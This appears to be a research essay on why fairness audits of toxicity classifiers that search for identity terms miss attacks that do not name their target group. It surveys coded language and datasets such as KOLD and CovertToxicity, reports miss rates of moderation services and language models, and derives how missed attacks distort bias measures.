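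A tweet can name only white people and yet attack everyone else. A search for "white" matches it, so the audit counts it as a comment about white people. The human labels don't always correct this. For "white revolution is the only solution", the labeller entered "white people" as the target group and gave the explanation that white people are superior to other races. An auditor who relied on the target labels alone would count this call for white supremacy as an attack on white people.

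### How readers work out the target

When a comment attacks a group without naming it, readers have to infer the target from either something else on the page or knowledge the writer expects them to have. A labeller who can't see the rest of the page or lacks that knowledge will miss the target.

A comment can refer to a group with a pronoun or leave the subject out entirely. Under a report about a new hostel for refugees, readers take "them" in "Send them home" to mean the refugees. "Not on my street" has no pronoun, so readers supply the missing subject. Readers couldn't identify the target from either comment alone. "Not on my street", for example, could equally be about a nightclub. Context can also show that an apparent attack isn't one. Rauh and colleagues point out that "They should all be killed" sounds toxic by itself but not after "I launched experiments with a bug in them."

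Many datasets include comments without their context. Wiegand and colleagues examined 500 posts from each of five datasets. Labellers had marked these posts as abusive, but none contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. On average across the datasets, the researchers could not assign 24% of the posts to any type of implicit abuse. Some were as short as "RIP" or "Ouch!", and many made sense as abuse only with a link, image or other context that the dataset lacked. Many of these posts may insult one person rather than a group, but readers cannot tell without the context.

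"Get back in the kitchen" attacks women without mentioning them. Readers recognize the stereotype that women belong in the kitchen and conclude that the writer is belittling someone for being a woman. They can infer this without further context because the stereotype is specific to women. Wiegand and colleagues note that such claims stop making sense if you substitute another group, whereas people accuse many groups of theft or violence. Readers of "They steal everything" therefore need the headline or thread to tell which group it targets.

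This also explains why deleting a group's name often fails to hide the target. Wiegand and colleagues blanked out the group's name in a joke about someone choosing between a career with ISIS and one with Al-Qaeda, and readers can still tell that the joke is about Muslims.

A bodily trait can also stand for a group, though less reliably. As an example of racism that mentions no race, Hartmann and colleagues quote a ToxiGen sentence claiming a "direct correlation" between the melanin in people's skin and their worth. Read literally, a direct correlation would mean that people with darker skin are worth more, so two careful labellers could agree that the sentence is racist but record different target groups.

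**Coded terms.** A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hostile, meaning for a narrower audience. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment". Most readers take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly. Some recognise an old antisemitic usage, combine it with what they believe about the speaker, and understand "Jewish". If criticised, the speaker can insist on the ordinary meaning.

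Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly from the United States, and sorted them by what they do. Some only signal the speaker's allegiance to others who share it. Others replace the name of a group with a stereotype-based term ("cosmopolitan"), an arbitrary substitute agreed within an online community, or the name of a well-known person who stands for the group, such as the financier George Soros in antisemitic posts. Readers who know the code can identify the target almost as easily as if it were named, but other readers may not notice that the comment has a target.

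**Allusions to events and movements.** Wiegand and colleagues discuss a joke that pairs Hitler with a pun on "gas". Anyone who knows about the Holocaust understands that it is about Jews, though it uses no stereotype. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the words most typical of hate against different groups and found that many relate to stereotypes, a group's history of oppression or current social movements. These associations differ between groups, which may partly explain why classifiers they trained on hate against one group often did badly on hate against another.

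Labellers can lack the knowledge needed to recognise such an attack too. ToxiGen contains a cheerful message thanking "MGTOW", short for Men Going Their Own Way. Labellers marked it as harmless, and Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest they didn't recognise the name of a misogynistic movement.

**Political issues.** A comment can attack a group through a policy or cause that people associate with it. The glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues lists "law and order" as a coded appeal to hostility towards Black people and "sex-based rights" as a coded appeal to hostility towards transgender people. The inference from phrase to group is weakest here, because people also use these phrases to state views about crime or law. A reader has to judge whether the writer means the group, and the evidence is usually in the writer's other posts or the rest of the thread.

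Praise for one group can also disparage another without naming it. *Latent Hatred*'s labellers read the tweet "this selfie is so white, i love it" as implying that minorities are worth less than white people, according to *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2022). That reading is more plausible if the tweet comes from someone linked to a hate group than if the same words appear under a photograph of a snowy garden.

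### What a longer list can find

If a comment refers to a group with a word that is missing from the list of identity terms, a longer list can find it, because the word has an established meaning. Slurs are the largest source of such words. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,310 English entries that Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, labels as derogatory, offensive or similar. Removing general insults and other terms that are not inherently derogatory towards a group left 3,904. Abbreviations are another source. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "txl", from the initials of the three syllables in the Chinese word for homosexual. Once auditors know such an abbreviation, they can add it to the list as they would a misspelling.

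Because some slurs also have harmless meanings, Liartis and colleagues use a language model to decide which meaning applies in a given text. They run a separate check, which doesn't use the vocabulary, to have a model look for attacks on groups. They treat a text as free of hate speech only if neither check finds any.

Searching for group names will not find an attack that doesn't name the group. An auditor could add "kitchen" to the terms for women, but the search would then also return comments about cooking and renovation, and it would still miss "So who's making dinner?"

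There are also discouragingly many ways to refer to a group without naming it. In *Target Span Detection for Implicit Harmful Content*, Jafari, Allan and Sarwar (2024) marked the words that refer to a target, directly or indirectly, in three datasets of harmful posts. In two of them, including the Implicit Hate Corpus, they found about 19,000 distinct targets, compared with about 1,000 in the original group labels. Their conclusion that there are nearly 20 times more implicit targets than the labels had identified is overstated, because the 19,000 include ordinary group names and probably count different wordings for the same people separately.

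The marks are also approximate. Jafari and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make them because it agreed best with three researchers on 50 posts, but the researchers' own markings overlapped only moderately. The method can only mark words that appear in a comment, so it cannot mark the target of "Not on my street", which contains no word for the people it attacks.

Coded terms fall between the two kinds. "Cosmopolitan" isn't a name for Jewish people in ordinary English, so a comment that uses it as a code is an unnamed attack, but a search can find the word. Adding coded terms to a list will catch some attacks that group names miss, but it will also bring in comments that use the same words innocently. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used large language models to separate coded uses of dog whistles from ordinary ones, and collected 16,550 examples they were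 confident were coded. An auditor who adds coded terms needs a similar step to keep irrelevant comments out of the group.

Those comments can change the audit's result. Suppose an audit has 1,000 harmless comments about Jewish people and the classifier wrongly flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. The auditor then adds "cosmopolitan" to the list of identity terms, which brings in 1,000 harmless comments about cities and cocktails, and the classifier flags 10 of these. The rate falls to 110 in 2,000, or 5.5%. The false positive rate for comments about Jewish people appears to have dropped by almost half, although the classifier hasn't changed.

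Coded terms also go out of date. Mendelsohn and colleagues explain that a dog whistle works only while outsiders don't notice it, so people keep replacing those that become known. They traced several through speeches in the US Congress. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder while on leave from prison. That year the politicians who used Horton's name were extremely conservative on average. Critics soon called the advertisement racist, and before long more liberal speakers were using the name. A search for "Willie Horton" in later speeches would presumably find many people condemning the tactic.

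An ordinary phrase can also acquire a coded use. The average politics of members of Congress who said "property rights" began moving to the right in the 1960s, while the shift for "welfare reform" began only in the 1990s. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the phrases became dog whistles at different times. A list of coded terms therefore suits comments from a particular period and community, and an auditor who borrows one should check that it fits the comments being tested. Even a current list will lack codes that outsiders have not discovered.

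### Whether an unnamed attack counts as an attack on a group

Researchers disagree about how explicitly a text must link an attack to a group. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) take a strict view and require the text to contain a stereotype, a slur or a characteristic of the group, which may be its name. "They should lock you up!" does not qualify, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority, but it would with a slur at the end. They reason that people can be hostile to a member of a group for other reasons than the membership, and in this example only the slur shows that the membership is the reason.

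The rule is also meant to make labelling more consistent. Khurana and colleagues argue that when a definition is vague, labellers apply their own, and models learn the resulting inconsistencies. Fourteen of the twenty English datasets they reviewed do not specify what kind of reference to a group a text must contain. In those datasets, whether an attack that doesn't name its target group was labelled as hate may have depended on who labelled it.

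Their criteria include more attacks that don't name a group than the example suggests. "Get back in the kitchen" would count as a reference to a group, because a stereotype is enough. "White revolution is the only solution" also counts, because they take "white" to imply a revolution against people who aren't white. Labellers can also use evidence from elsewhere, such as another tweet in the thread, if the task provides it. They exclude an attack if nothing the labeller can see links it to a group.

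Other definitions put less weight on the wording. The United Nations counts as hate speech any communication that attacks people "on the basis of who they are", and Liartis and colleagues adopt this definition. It doesn't say that the words must state that basis, although Liartis and colleagues describe attacks without slurs as "explicitly" targeting a group when they explain how they apply it. ElSherief and colleagues include coded and indirect language in their definition, such as metaphor and roundabout phrasing. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as an act of discrimination that works through language to deny people equal opportunities and rights. Whether a comment qualifies then depends on what it does to its targets, and "Send them home" under a story about refugees does the same thing as "Send the refugees home".

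The broader definitions fit how people encounter comments, since readers see the headline and the people under attack know who "them" means. But labellers must then guess at intentions, and some will mistake an argument about welfare or crime for an attack on a group. A strict rule avoids many of these mistakes but misses attacks that readers of the page would have understood. Khurana and colleagues say that the right breadth depends on the purpose, and that a platform is likely to want a broader definition than a system that supports law enforcement.

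The dispute over definitions has a narrower effect on a toxicity audit than on a hate speech dataset. "They should lock you up!" may be toxic whoever it addresses, so the classifier should flag it under either definition. The choice of definition affects only which group's false negative rate includes the comment. It belongs to the background under the strict definition, but under a broader one it may count as an attack on Muslims, for example, only if the labeller can see the thread that shows why.

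## How common unnamed attacks are and how often classifiers miss them

Most datasets of toxic comments don't record whether an attack on a group names the group. The most direct count comes from *KOLD* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 40,429 comments on Korean news articles and YouTube videos. Annotators marked the words that showed whom each offensive comment was aimed at. They found no such words in 55.1% of the comments aimed at a group.

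A search for identity terms would miss nearly all of those comments, but a classifier might still flag the openly hostile ones, such as "They're all idiots". Most of the evidence on what classifiers miss concerns subtle hostility, often in comments that do name the group.

### Unnamed attacks in Korean comments

Three people judged each comment in KOLD with the headline or video title in view. If they found it offensive, they recorded whether it targeted a group, an individual, something else such as a company, or nobody in particular. Of the 12,413 comments they found to be aimed at groups, about 6,800 had no marked target. For example, under a news report headed "Islam in Korea", one commenter wrote that "what matters is the fact that (they) kill people". The translation adds the bracketed subject, which the Korean leaves out.

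The 55.1% only approximates the share of unnamed attacks. Jeong and colleagues kept a marked word only if enough labellers had marked it ("more than two out of three", presumably meaning at least two). If only one labeller marked "Muslims", the comment would count as having no marked target even though it names the group, which would make the figure too high. But the count also leaves out some unnamed attacks. Under a headline about protecting Afghan refugees, labellers judged "Snap out of it" offensive but untargeted, although the writer may have meant the refugees or the people campaigning for them.

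Labellers marked slurs as well as neutral names, so an auditor's list of neutral terms would also miss some of the other 44.9%.

Korean speakers often omit a subject that is clear from context. Jeong and colleagues expect similar results in other languages that allow this, such as Arabic and Chinese. English usually requires a subject, but the subject can be a pronoun. The comment about Islam contains "they" in English, but a search for identity terms would still miss it. Unnamed attacks may well make up a smaller share in English, but English grammar doesn't guarantee that the share is small.

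The choice of articles probably raised the 55.1% figure. Jeong and colleagues used keywords to find articles and videos likely to attract abusive comments. A comment under a headline about Islam can attack Muslims without using the word, but readers would not understand the same attack under a football report. The mix of targeted groups also differs from that in most English datasets. Feminists were the most frequent target, followed by LGBTQ+ people and women, and only 175 comments attacked Black people. The figure covers all groups together, so it could hide large differences between them.

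Jeong and colleagues also tested how much the headline helps a classifier. They trained a Korean version of the language model BERT with and without it. The scores are F1, out of 100:

| Task | Comment only | Comment and headline |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the comment is offensive | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Decide what kind of target it has | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Identify the group | 42.8 | 55.9 |

The headline made it much easier to identify the group but barely helped the model recognise offence. This suggests that leaving out a group's name hides the target far more than it hides the hostility. The result may also help explain why earlier studies disagree, as Jeong and colleagues note, about whether context helps detect offensive language. But the scores cover all comments, including harmless ones and attacks that name the group, so they don't measure how many unnamed attacks the model missed.

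### Evidence from other datasets

The share is lower in the Persian dataset ParsHate, where 35% of hateful tweets do not name their target. Bokaei and colleagues asked labellers whether a tweet mentioned its target directly or invoked it "through non-literal language". A mocking nickname for a politician could therefore count as indirect, whereas KOLD's labellers could mark the nickname as the target, so the two percentages measure different things. Most of the Persian tweets also attack political targets, which few fairness audits cover.

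English datasets that mark words in the text offer no close equivalent. In TRuST, Atil and colleagues had labellers mark the words that made a text toxic. In 33% of the toxic texts, they marked the entire sentence, which suggests that no single word made it toxic, but the sentence could still contain the group's name. In the other texts they usually marked one word, such as "stupid" or "idiot", which doesn't show whether the group's name appears elsewhere. The words marked in HateXplain have the same drawback, because they may be an insult, the group's name or both.

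Jafari and colleagues marked references to targets in English posts, but they counted stereotypical characteristics as well as names. A list of names may therefore miss some posts with a marked target.

### How keyword sampling hides unnamed attacks

The way researchers collect comments can exclude unnamed attacks before anyone labels them. Abuse is so rare that a random sample would contain very little of it, so many researchers instead collect comments that contain a slur, a group's name or another word associated with abuse. This method misses attacks that contain none of those words.

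Suppose a site receives 1,000 toxic comments about Muslims, 300 of which contain no word for Muslims. A researcher collects every comment that contains a term from a long list of group names and slurs. The search finds 630 of the 700 comments that name Muslims. It also finds 12 of the 300 unnamed attacks, because they mention another group on the list. The dataset therefore has 642 attacks on Muslims, of which 12 (1.9%) are unnamed, compared with 30% on the site.

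An auditor who tested an identity-term list on that dataset would conclude that the list finds nearly every attack, because the comments were selected with a similar list. The dataset would also contain hardly any unnamed attacks for training a classifier.

The effect depends on what researchers use the keywords to select. Jeong and colleagues used them to select articles and videos, so comments on those could enter KOLD whatever their wording. ElSherief and colleagues used them to select the tweets themselves, so a tweet such as "Send them home" could enter the Implicit Hate Corpus only if it contained a keyword. Some of those keywords were not group names, so some attacks that named no group could still be included.

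Researchers can use a classifier instead of keywords to choose comments, but if they mostly label comments with high toxicity scores, they will find few attacks that the classifier scores low. Studies of hidden toxicity have therefore looked among low-scoring comments.

### Offensive posts with low scores

Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, call an offensive comment veiled if existing tools fail to detect it. They note that lexicons can't find such comments and that random sampling finds very few. They therefore started with posts from Social Bias Frames that had at least one target group and that more than half of the labellers considered offensive. They kept the roughly 3,000 with the lowest toxicity scores from Perspective, so that the average score matched that of ordinary Reddit posts, 0.17. They trained a version of BERT to imitate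 Perspective's decisions, and it caught 97.2% of openly offensive test posts but only 1.2% of the veiled ones.

Every post in the veiled set scored below 0.5, so Perspective missed all of them at that threshold by design. The result shows that the imitation was accurate, but not how common such misses are, so the 1.2% is not the share of subtle attacks that Perspective catches.

The veiled posts did not necessarily leave the group unnamed either. Labellers recorded a target group for each post, but this doesn't show that the post named the group, because they could have inferred it. Most of the published examples, such as "I just prefer the straight part of you to the gay part", name the group or use a slur. Perspective scored a joke that compares "an African" with a bench at 0.1. It also gave some posts low scores because it failed to recognise misspellings or open abuse.

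Han and Tsvetkov then traced the model's errors on 100 veiled posts to the training posts that had most influenced those errors. Of the 500 most influential posts, 290 were veiled offences labelled "harmless", compared with about 100 in a random selection. Correcting the labels among the 2,000 most influential posts raised the share of veiled test posts caught to 37.5%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4%. A model trained with every label correct caught 76.0%, with a false positive rate of 5.2%. Much of the original failure therefore came from wrong training labels rather than from posts that were impossible to recognise.

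### CovertToxicity

Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021), a team from Google and Jigsaw, used the same approach on Civil Comments in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*. They looked for comments that Perspective scored low although raters had marked them as identity attacks. They kept a comment only if at least one rater, but no more than 40%, had called it toxic. The comment also needed at least one identity label, meaning that raters had connected it with a group. About 50,000 comments passed these filters and became the CovertToxicity dataset.

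New raters then judged whether each comment was overtly offensive, covertly offensive or not offensive. In an early version of the task, 43% of raters gave the wrong answer for "Peter is an idiot", which is overt. Adding two questions that prompted raters to think about the difference between the categories cut this to 5%. Raters still often missed stereotypes and veiled threats, so Nario and colleagues added a table of examples to the instructions.

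Of the roughly 316,000 individual ratings in the final data, 38.1% were "covertly offensive", 10.8% "overtly offensive" and 49.7% "not offensive", with the rest unsure. Because these percentages count ratings, the share of comments that were covertly toxic may be different. Raters most often identified the covert offence as humour (33.2%), followed by obfuscation (25.7%), which includes deliberate misspellings and coded words.

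Nario and colleagues trained one version of BERT on the ordinary toxicity labels and another on both those and the new covert labels. On comments that most raters considered covertly offensive, the average score rose from 0.21 with the first version to 0.44 with the second. But the AUC for separating these from the other test comments rose only from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.59, so the second version must have raised the scores of many other comments too. In a separate test, it scored a harmless remark about the wrestling hall of fame at 0.29, up from 0.02.

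The AUC of 0.52 understates how well the ordinary model found toxicity. Comments that most raters considered overtly offensive counted as negative examples because they were not covert, so the model's AUC fell when it correctly gave them high scores. The test was also difficult because an earlier set of raters had disagreed about every comment, including the harmless ones.

On low-scoring posts from Social Bias Frames, retraining raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.78. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the retrained model still caught only 18% of the covertly offensive posts, up from 4%. One of these posts, addressed to a woman studying engineering, says of engineers, "I always picture them as men." The ordinary model scored it at 0.19 and the retrained one at 0.71. The post belittles women but mentions only men, so a word search would assign it to the wrong group.

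This search for hidden toxicity excluded some of the attacks that were hardest to recognise. A comment could enter the dataset only if raters had recognised which group it was about and at least one rater had called it toxic. Some unnamed attacks will have met both conditions, since a rater can recognise a group without seeing its name, but Nario and colleagues didn't record how many comments named their target. The AUCs therefore apply to a mixture of named and unnamed attacks.

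### Where Perspective and its readers disagreed

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. The comments didn't have to mention or target a group, and five people rated each one. The researchers then examined 200 comments on which the participants and Perspective disagreed most. Perspective's score was too high for half of these and too low for the other half.

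Profanity explained 82% of the high scores, such as the one for "holy shit, you are perfect!" Of the 100 comments that Perspective scored too low, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Another 17 were political, 11 were about sex and nine were threats.

The 39% comes from the 100 most extreme disagreements, not a random sample, so it isn't the share of all Perspective's misses that attack a group. It also doesn't show that Perspective was worse at catching attacks on groups than other toxic comments, because participants described about half of all the toxic comments as identity attacks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since participants could choose several categories and the researchers assigned each of the 100 comments to one. Kumar and colleagues didn't record whether the 39 comments named their targets, though their one example does, mentioning both "white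 people" and "coloured people".

Kumar and colleagues also limited what they could find by choosing comments according to their Perspective score and taking only 5% of them from those scoring below 0.1. Participants considered about 2% of these low-scoring comments toxic. If 80,000 of a site's 100,000 comments scored that low, the same rate would produce 1,600 toxic comments that moderators would probably not see. It is unknown how many of those would be attacks on groups.

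They also tested an Instagram feature that warned users before they posted an abusive comment. It flagged only 41 of 150 comments that participants had rated very or extremely toxic, and none of 50 harmless ones. Almost half of the comments it flagged were identity attacks, but again, the results don't show whether those comments named the group.

### Commercial services in 2024

The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues tested the same five commercial services on four datasets, which allows a comparison of subtle and open hostility. The table gives each service's false negative rates. SBIC is the collection of posts from Social Bias Frames.

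| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 20% | 25.1% | 51.9% |
| Google | 1.8% | 4% | 22.4% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 10.3% | 42% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 8.9% | 53.4% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 20.6% | 55% | 75.4% |

Every service missed a larger share of toxic text on SBIC and ToxiGen, where hostility is mostly implicit, than on the other two datasets. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The test set was balanced, so the service's reported accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54% of toxic text. Its reported F1 score also fits a miss rate of about 54%.

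These miss rates combine attacks that name a group with attacks that don't. Most ToxiGen statements name their groups. Hartmann and colleagues write that ToxiGen has many sentences without identity terms, but they don't count them or measure their miss rate separately. SBIC also mixes named and unnamed attacks. The results therefore show that the services struggled with implicit hostility overall, but not how often they missed unnamed attacks.

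Some of the difference between datasets comes from how the researchers chose the texts. The overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen cover only texts whose labellers all agreed. In Civil Comments, this removed disputed comments like those in CovertToxicity, so the miss rates of 1.8% to 28.1% are for the clearer cases.

The number of toxic statements a classifier misses also depends on its threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the toxic statements in ToxiGen while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually ranked toxic statements above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the toxic ones.

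Hartmann and colleagues coded 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain to find out why the services missed them. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate, such as jokes and sarcasm. Another 4% to 9% contained positive words that seemed to cause the miss. "Lucky" was among the words that contributed most to misses for three of the five services.

A further 8% to 15% of the coded misses, about 11% over all five services, had a "paraphrased target", meaning that the text referred to a group in a way the service failed to recognise. This category is the audit's closest count of misses caused by how a text refers to its target. However, the two examples given for Amazon are slurs, so they are unlisted mentions that a longer list could find. Some unnamed attacks are probably also coded as implicit hate, since that code doesn't record whether the group was named.

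The coders also judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful, contrary to the datasets' labels, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. The published miss rates may therefore be somewhat too high.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely on identity terms and have trouble when those terms are absent. This is plausible, since removing a word that raises a comment's score should lower the score. But they present only individual misses and the words that influenced them. They don't compare miss rates between attacks that name a group and equally hostile attacks that don't.

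The paper's abstract singles out LGBTQIA+ people as the group the services protect worst, but according to its results section, hate against disabled people most often went undetected. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's AUC was lowest for LGBTQIA+ people (0.49), Google's for disabled people (0.41), Amazon's for Black people (0.68) and Perspective's for Latinx people (0.72). OpenAI's was highest for disabled people (0.93). An auditor can't assume that the group one service protects worst is also the one another protects worst.

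### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models catch more toxic text than the older services, but results still depend heavily on the test. On TRuST, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught 85% of toxic texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83% and OpenAI's o4-mini 90%. About 30% of the texts these models flagged were harmless. Across models and target groups, accuracy ranged from 41% to 100%, though some groups had fewer than ten test texts. These models are several generations old, and the results don't separate texts that name a group from those that don't.

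*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) tested newer models, but its scores combine different kinds of error. On HateXplain, GPT-5-chat had an average F1 of 0.62 over three labels: hateful, offensive and normal. A model that labels a hateful post "offensive" loses points even though a moderator would still see the post. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, a small Llama model trained for the study on a few hundred examples scored 0.69 when sorting tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. Neither score gives a miss rate, and the paper doesn't report whether the texts named their targets.

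*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (January 2026) gives miss rates for implicit hate. The standard ways of prompting a language model missed 41% to 58% of hateful texts. A system in which several AI agents work together missed 25% on average across six target groups. For Black people, it missed 25% and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless texts. Without the step in which the agents consult each other, the system did particularly badly on texts about women and LGBTQ people. Many of the remaining errors involved stereotypes that readers need social or political knowledge to understand. The paper breaks down its results by target group but not by whether the text named the group.

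Models do far better when the hostility is mostly plain and the text names the group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of short sentences in which researchers can swap one group's name for another. For each model, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones passed was between 95.3% and 96.6%, so even the weakest model missed at most 9.4% of the hateful sentences. Models still sometimes missed an attack on one group while flagging the same sentence about every other group tested.

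Naming can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between these two studies, because they used different models and texts, and only a small part of HateCheck tests implicit hate. The studies also don't show how well guard models such as Llama Guard would do. Developers train these models specifically for moderation, and they may miss different comments than general-purpose models do.

Some researchers have begun to treat hidden targets as a separate problem. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a system that uses different methods for three types of implicit hate: comments a reader can recognise as hateful from the wording, comments whose target the reader has to work out, and comments that need missing context. Miss rates for each type would help auditors tell how much harder a comment is to detect when its target is hidden.

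## What the missed comments do to the measured bias

When an identity-term list misses an attack, the attack is left out of the false negative rate for the group it targeted. The size of the resulting error depends on how many attacks the list misses and whether the classifier labels them non-toxic more often than the attacks the list matches. Because the list and the classifier can both fail on the same comment, this section uses "miss" for the list's failures and "pass" for the classifier's.

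### The match-share formula

Suppose N toxic comments attack a group. The list matches a share m of them, which is the match share. The classifier passes a fraction f of the matched attacks and a fraction u of the missed ones, so it passes fmN matched attacks and u(1 − m)N missed ones. Dividing the total by N gives the group's true false negative rate:

F = mf + (1 − m)u

The auditor measures only f. In the invented example below, the classifier fails to flag 10% of the attacks that the list matches and 50% of those that the list misses. These rates are the same for both groups, but the list matches a far larger share of the attacks on Muslims than of those on women.

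| | Muslims (m = 0.9) | Women (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks the list matches | 900 | 500 |
| Matched attacks the classifier passes | 90 | 50 |
| Missed attacks the classifier passes | 50 | 250 |
| True false negative rate | 14% | 30% |
| Rate the auditor reports | 10% | 10% |

The auditor reports no gap between the groups, although the classifier passes more than twice as many attacks on women.

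Subtracting f from F gives the auditor's error, (1 − m)(u − f), which is 4 percentage points for Muslims and 20 for women. The error is zero if the list matches every attack or if the classifier passes matched and unmatched attacks equally often. It can also be negative, because a list of neutral terms misses attacks that use only slurs, and a classifier may catch nearly all of those. With m = 0.8, f = 10% and u = 2%, the true rate is 8.4%, so the auditor's figure of 10% is slightly too high.

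The formula also shows that an audit can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose the classifier passes 15% of matched attacks on Muslims instead of 10%. The auditor reports that Muslims are worse protected than women by 5 points, but the true rates are 18.5% for Muslims and 30% for women. Equal match shares don't guarantee a correct comparison either. Suppose the list matches half the attacks on each of two groups, and the classifier passes 50% of the attacks the list misses on both. If it also passes 20% of the matched attacks on one group and 10% on the other, the auditor reports a gap of 10 points, while the true rates are 35% and 30%, a gap of 5.

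An auditor who knows m and f but not u can still work out a range for F. The classifier might catch every attack the list missed or none of them, so F lies between mf and mf + (1 − m). That range is 9% to 19% for Muslims and 5% to 55% for women. Because the ranges overlap, the auditor cannot tell from them which group the classifier protects worse. The width of each range is 1 − m, so if a list matched only the 44.9% of attacks on groups in which Jeong and colleagues found a marked target, the range would be 55 points wide.

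The formula assumes that every toxic comment the list matches attacks the group, but some attack somebody else, like the template sentence in which a gay person insults "you". Suppose 60% of the matched toxic comments attack the group, and the classifier passes 20% of those as non-toxic. Suppose it passes only 5% of the rest, because they are blunt insults. The auditor would report that the classifier passes 14% of attacks on the group (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5%), which is too low even for the attacks the list found.

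### Missed attacks in the background

A missed attack also ends up in the background, the set of comments the auditor compares the group with. To show the effect, the table adds two attacks on the group that the list misses, with scores of 0.25 and 0.4, to the 16 invented scores used earlier to explain the bias measures. It compares the results when the auditor leaves the two attacks in the background, as a word search would, and when the auditor moves them to the subgroup, where they belong.

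| Measure | Both attacks in the background | Both attacks in the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Positive AEG | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Negative AEG | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Subgroup false negative rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 33% |
| Background false negative rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Subgroup false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

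At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier fails to flag two toxic comments, and both attack the group. The word search counts both errors in the background, so the group appears perfectly protected and everyone else badly protected. The positive AEG changes sign for the same reason. With the word search, toxic comments about the group seem to score higher than other toxic comments, but they actually tend to score lower.

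The change in BPSN AUC is the most misleading. This measure compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments, whose scores here are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The missed attack that scores 0.25 outranks one of these, and the one that scores 0.4 outranks two. Adding both attacks to the background therefore adds eight pairs, of which only three are in the right order, and the AUC falls from 14/16 to 17/24. A low BPSN AUC can come either from harmless subgroup comments that score too high or from toxic background comments that score too low. Here the fall comes entirely from the second cause, because the classifier gave low scores to abuse of the group. An auditor who follows Borkan and colleagues will read the low value as a sign of false positives, and would report that the classifier excessively flags harmless comments about the same group.

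This effect is large here because the two attacks make up a third of the toxic background comments. On a big, varied test set it will usually be small. Suppose 500 of 10,000 toxic background comments are attacks on women that the list missed. If pairs of comments are in the right order as often as in the small example, the missed attacks lower the BPSN AUC only from 0.875 to about 0.85. Leaving them out of the subgroup causes a much larger error in the subgroup AUC. If the list has missed half the attacks on women, the auditor reports 0.94 when the subgroup AUC should be about 0.66.

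Error rates follow the same pattern. Suppose the classifier passes 50 of the 500 matched attacks on women and 2,000 of the 10,000 toxic comments in the background. The auditor reports a false negative rate of 10% for women and 20% for everyone else, and concludes that women are unusually well protected. If the background contains another 500 attacks on women, and the classifier passed 250 of them, the true rates are 30% for women and 18.4% for everyone else. The correction triples the rate for women but lowers the background rate by less than two points. The background rate changes more when a test set covers only a few groups, because each group's unmatched attacks then make up more of the background.

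### Estimates from guessed groups

The statistical theory of unreliable group labels comes mostly from lending and medicine. American credit card companies and car lenders are not allowed to require applicants to state their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out the error that results from assigning each person to the most likely group and treating that guess as fact.

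One of their examples has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. In the rich one, 70 people belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged one, and the numbers are reversed in the poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who guesses race from the neighbourhood counts everyone in the rich one as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and reports a gap of 100 points. The analyst's errors are tied to the outcome because the neighbourhood determines both the guessed race and the lender's decision.

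The match-share formula is a special case of Chen and colleagues' general formula, which has three terms. Two of them are zero if the analyst never counts a non-member as part of the group. For toxic comments, with "the classifier passes it" as the outcome, the remaining term is (1 − m)(f − u), which is the reported rate minus the true rate.

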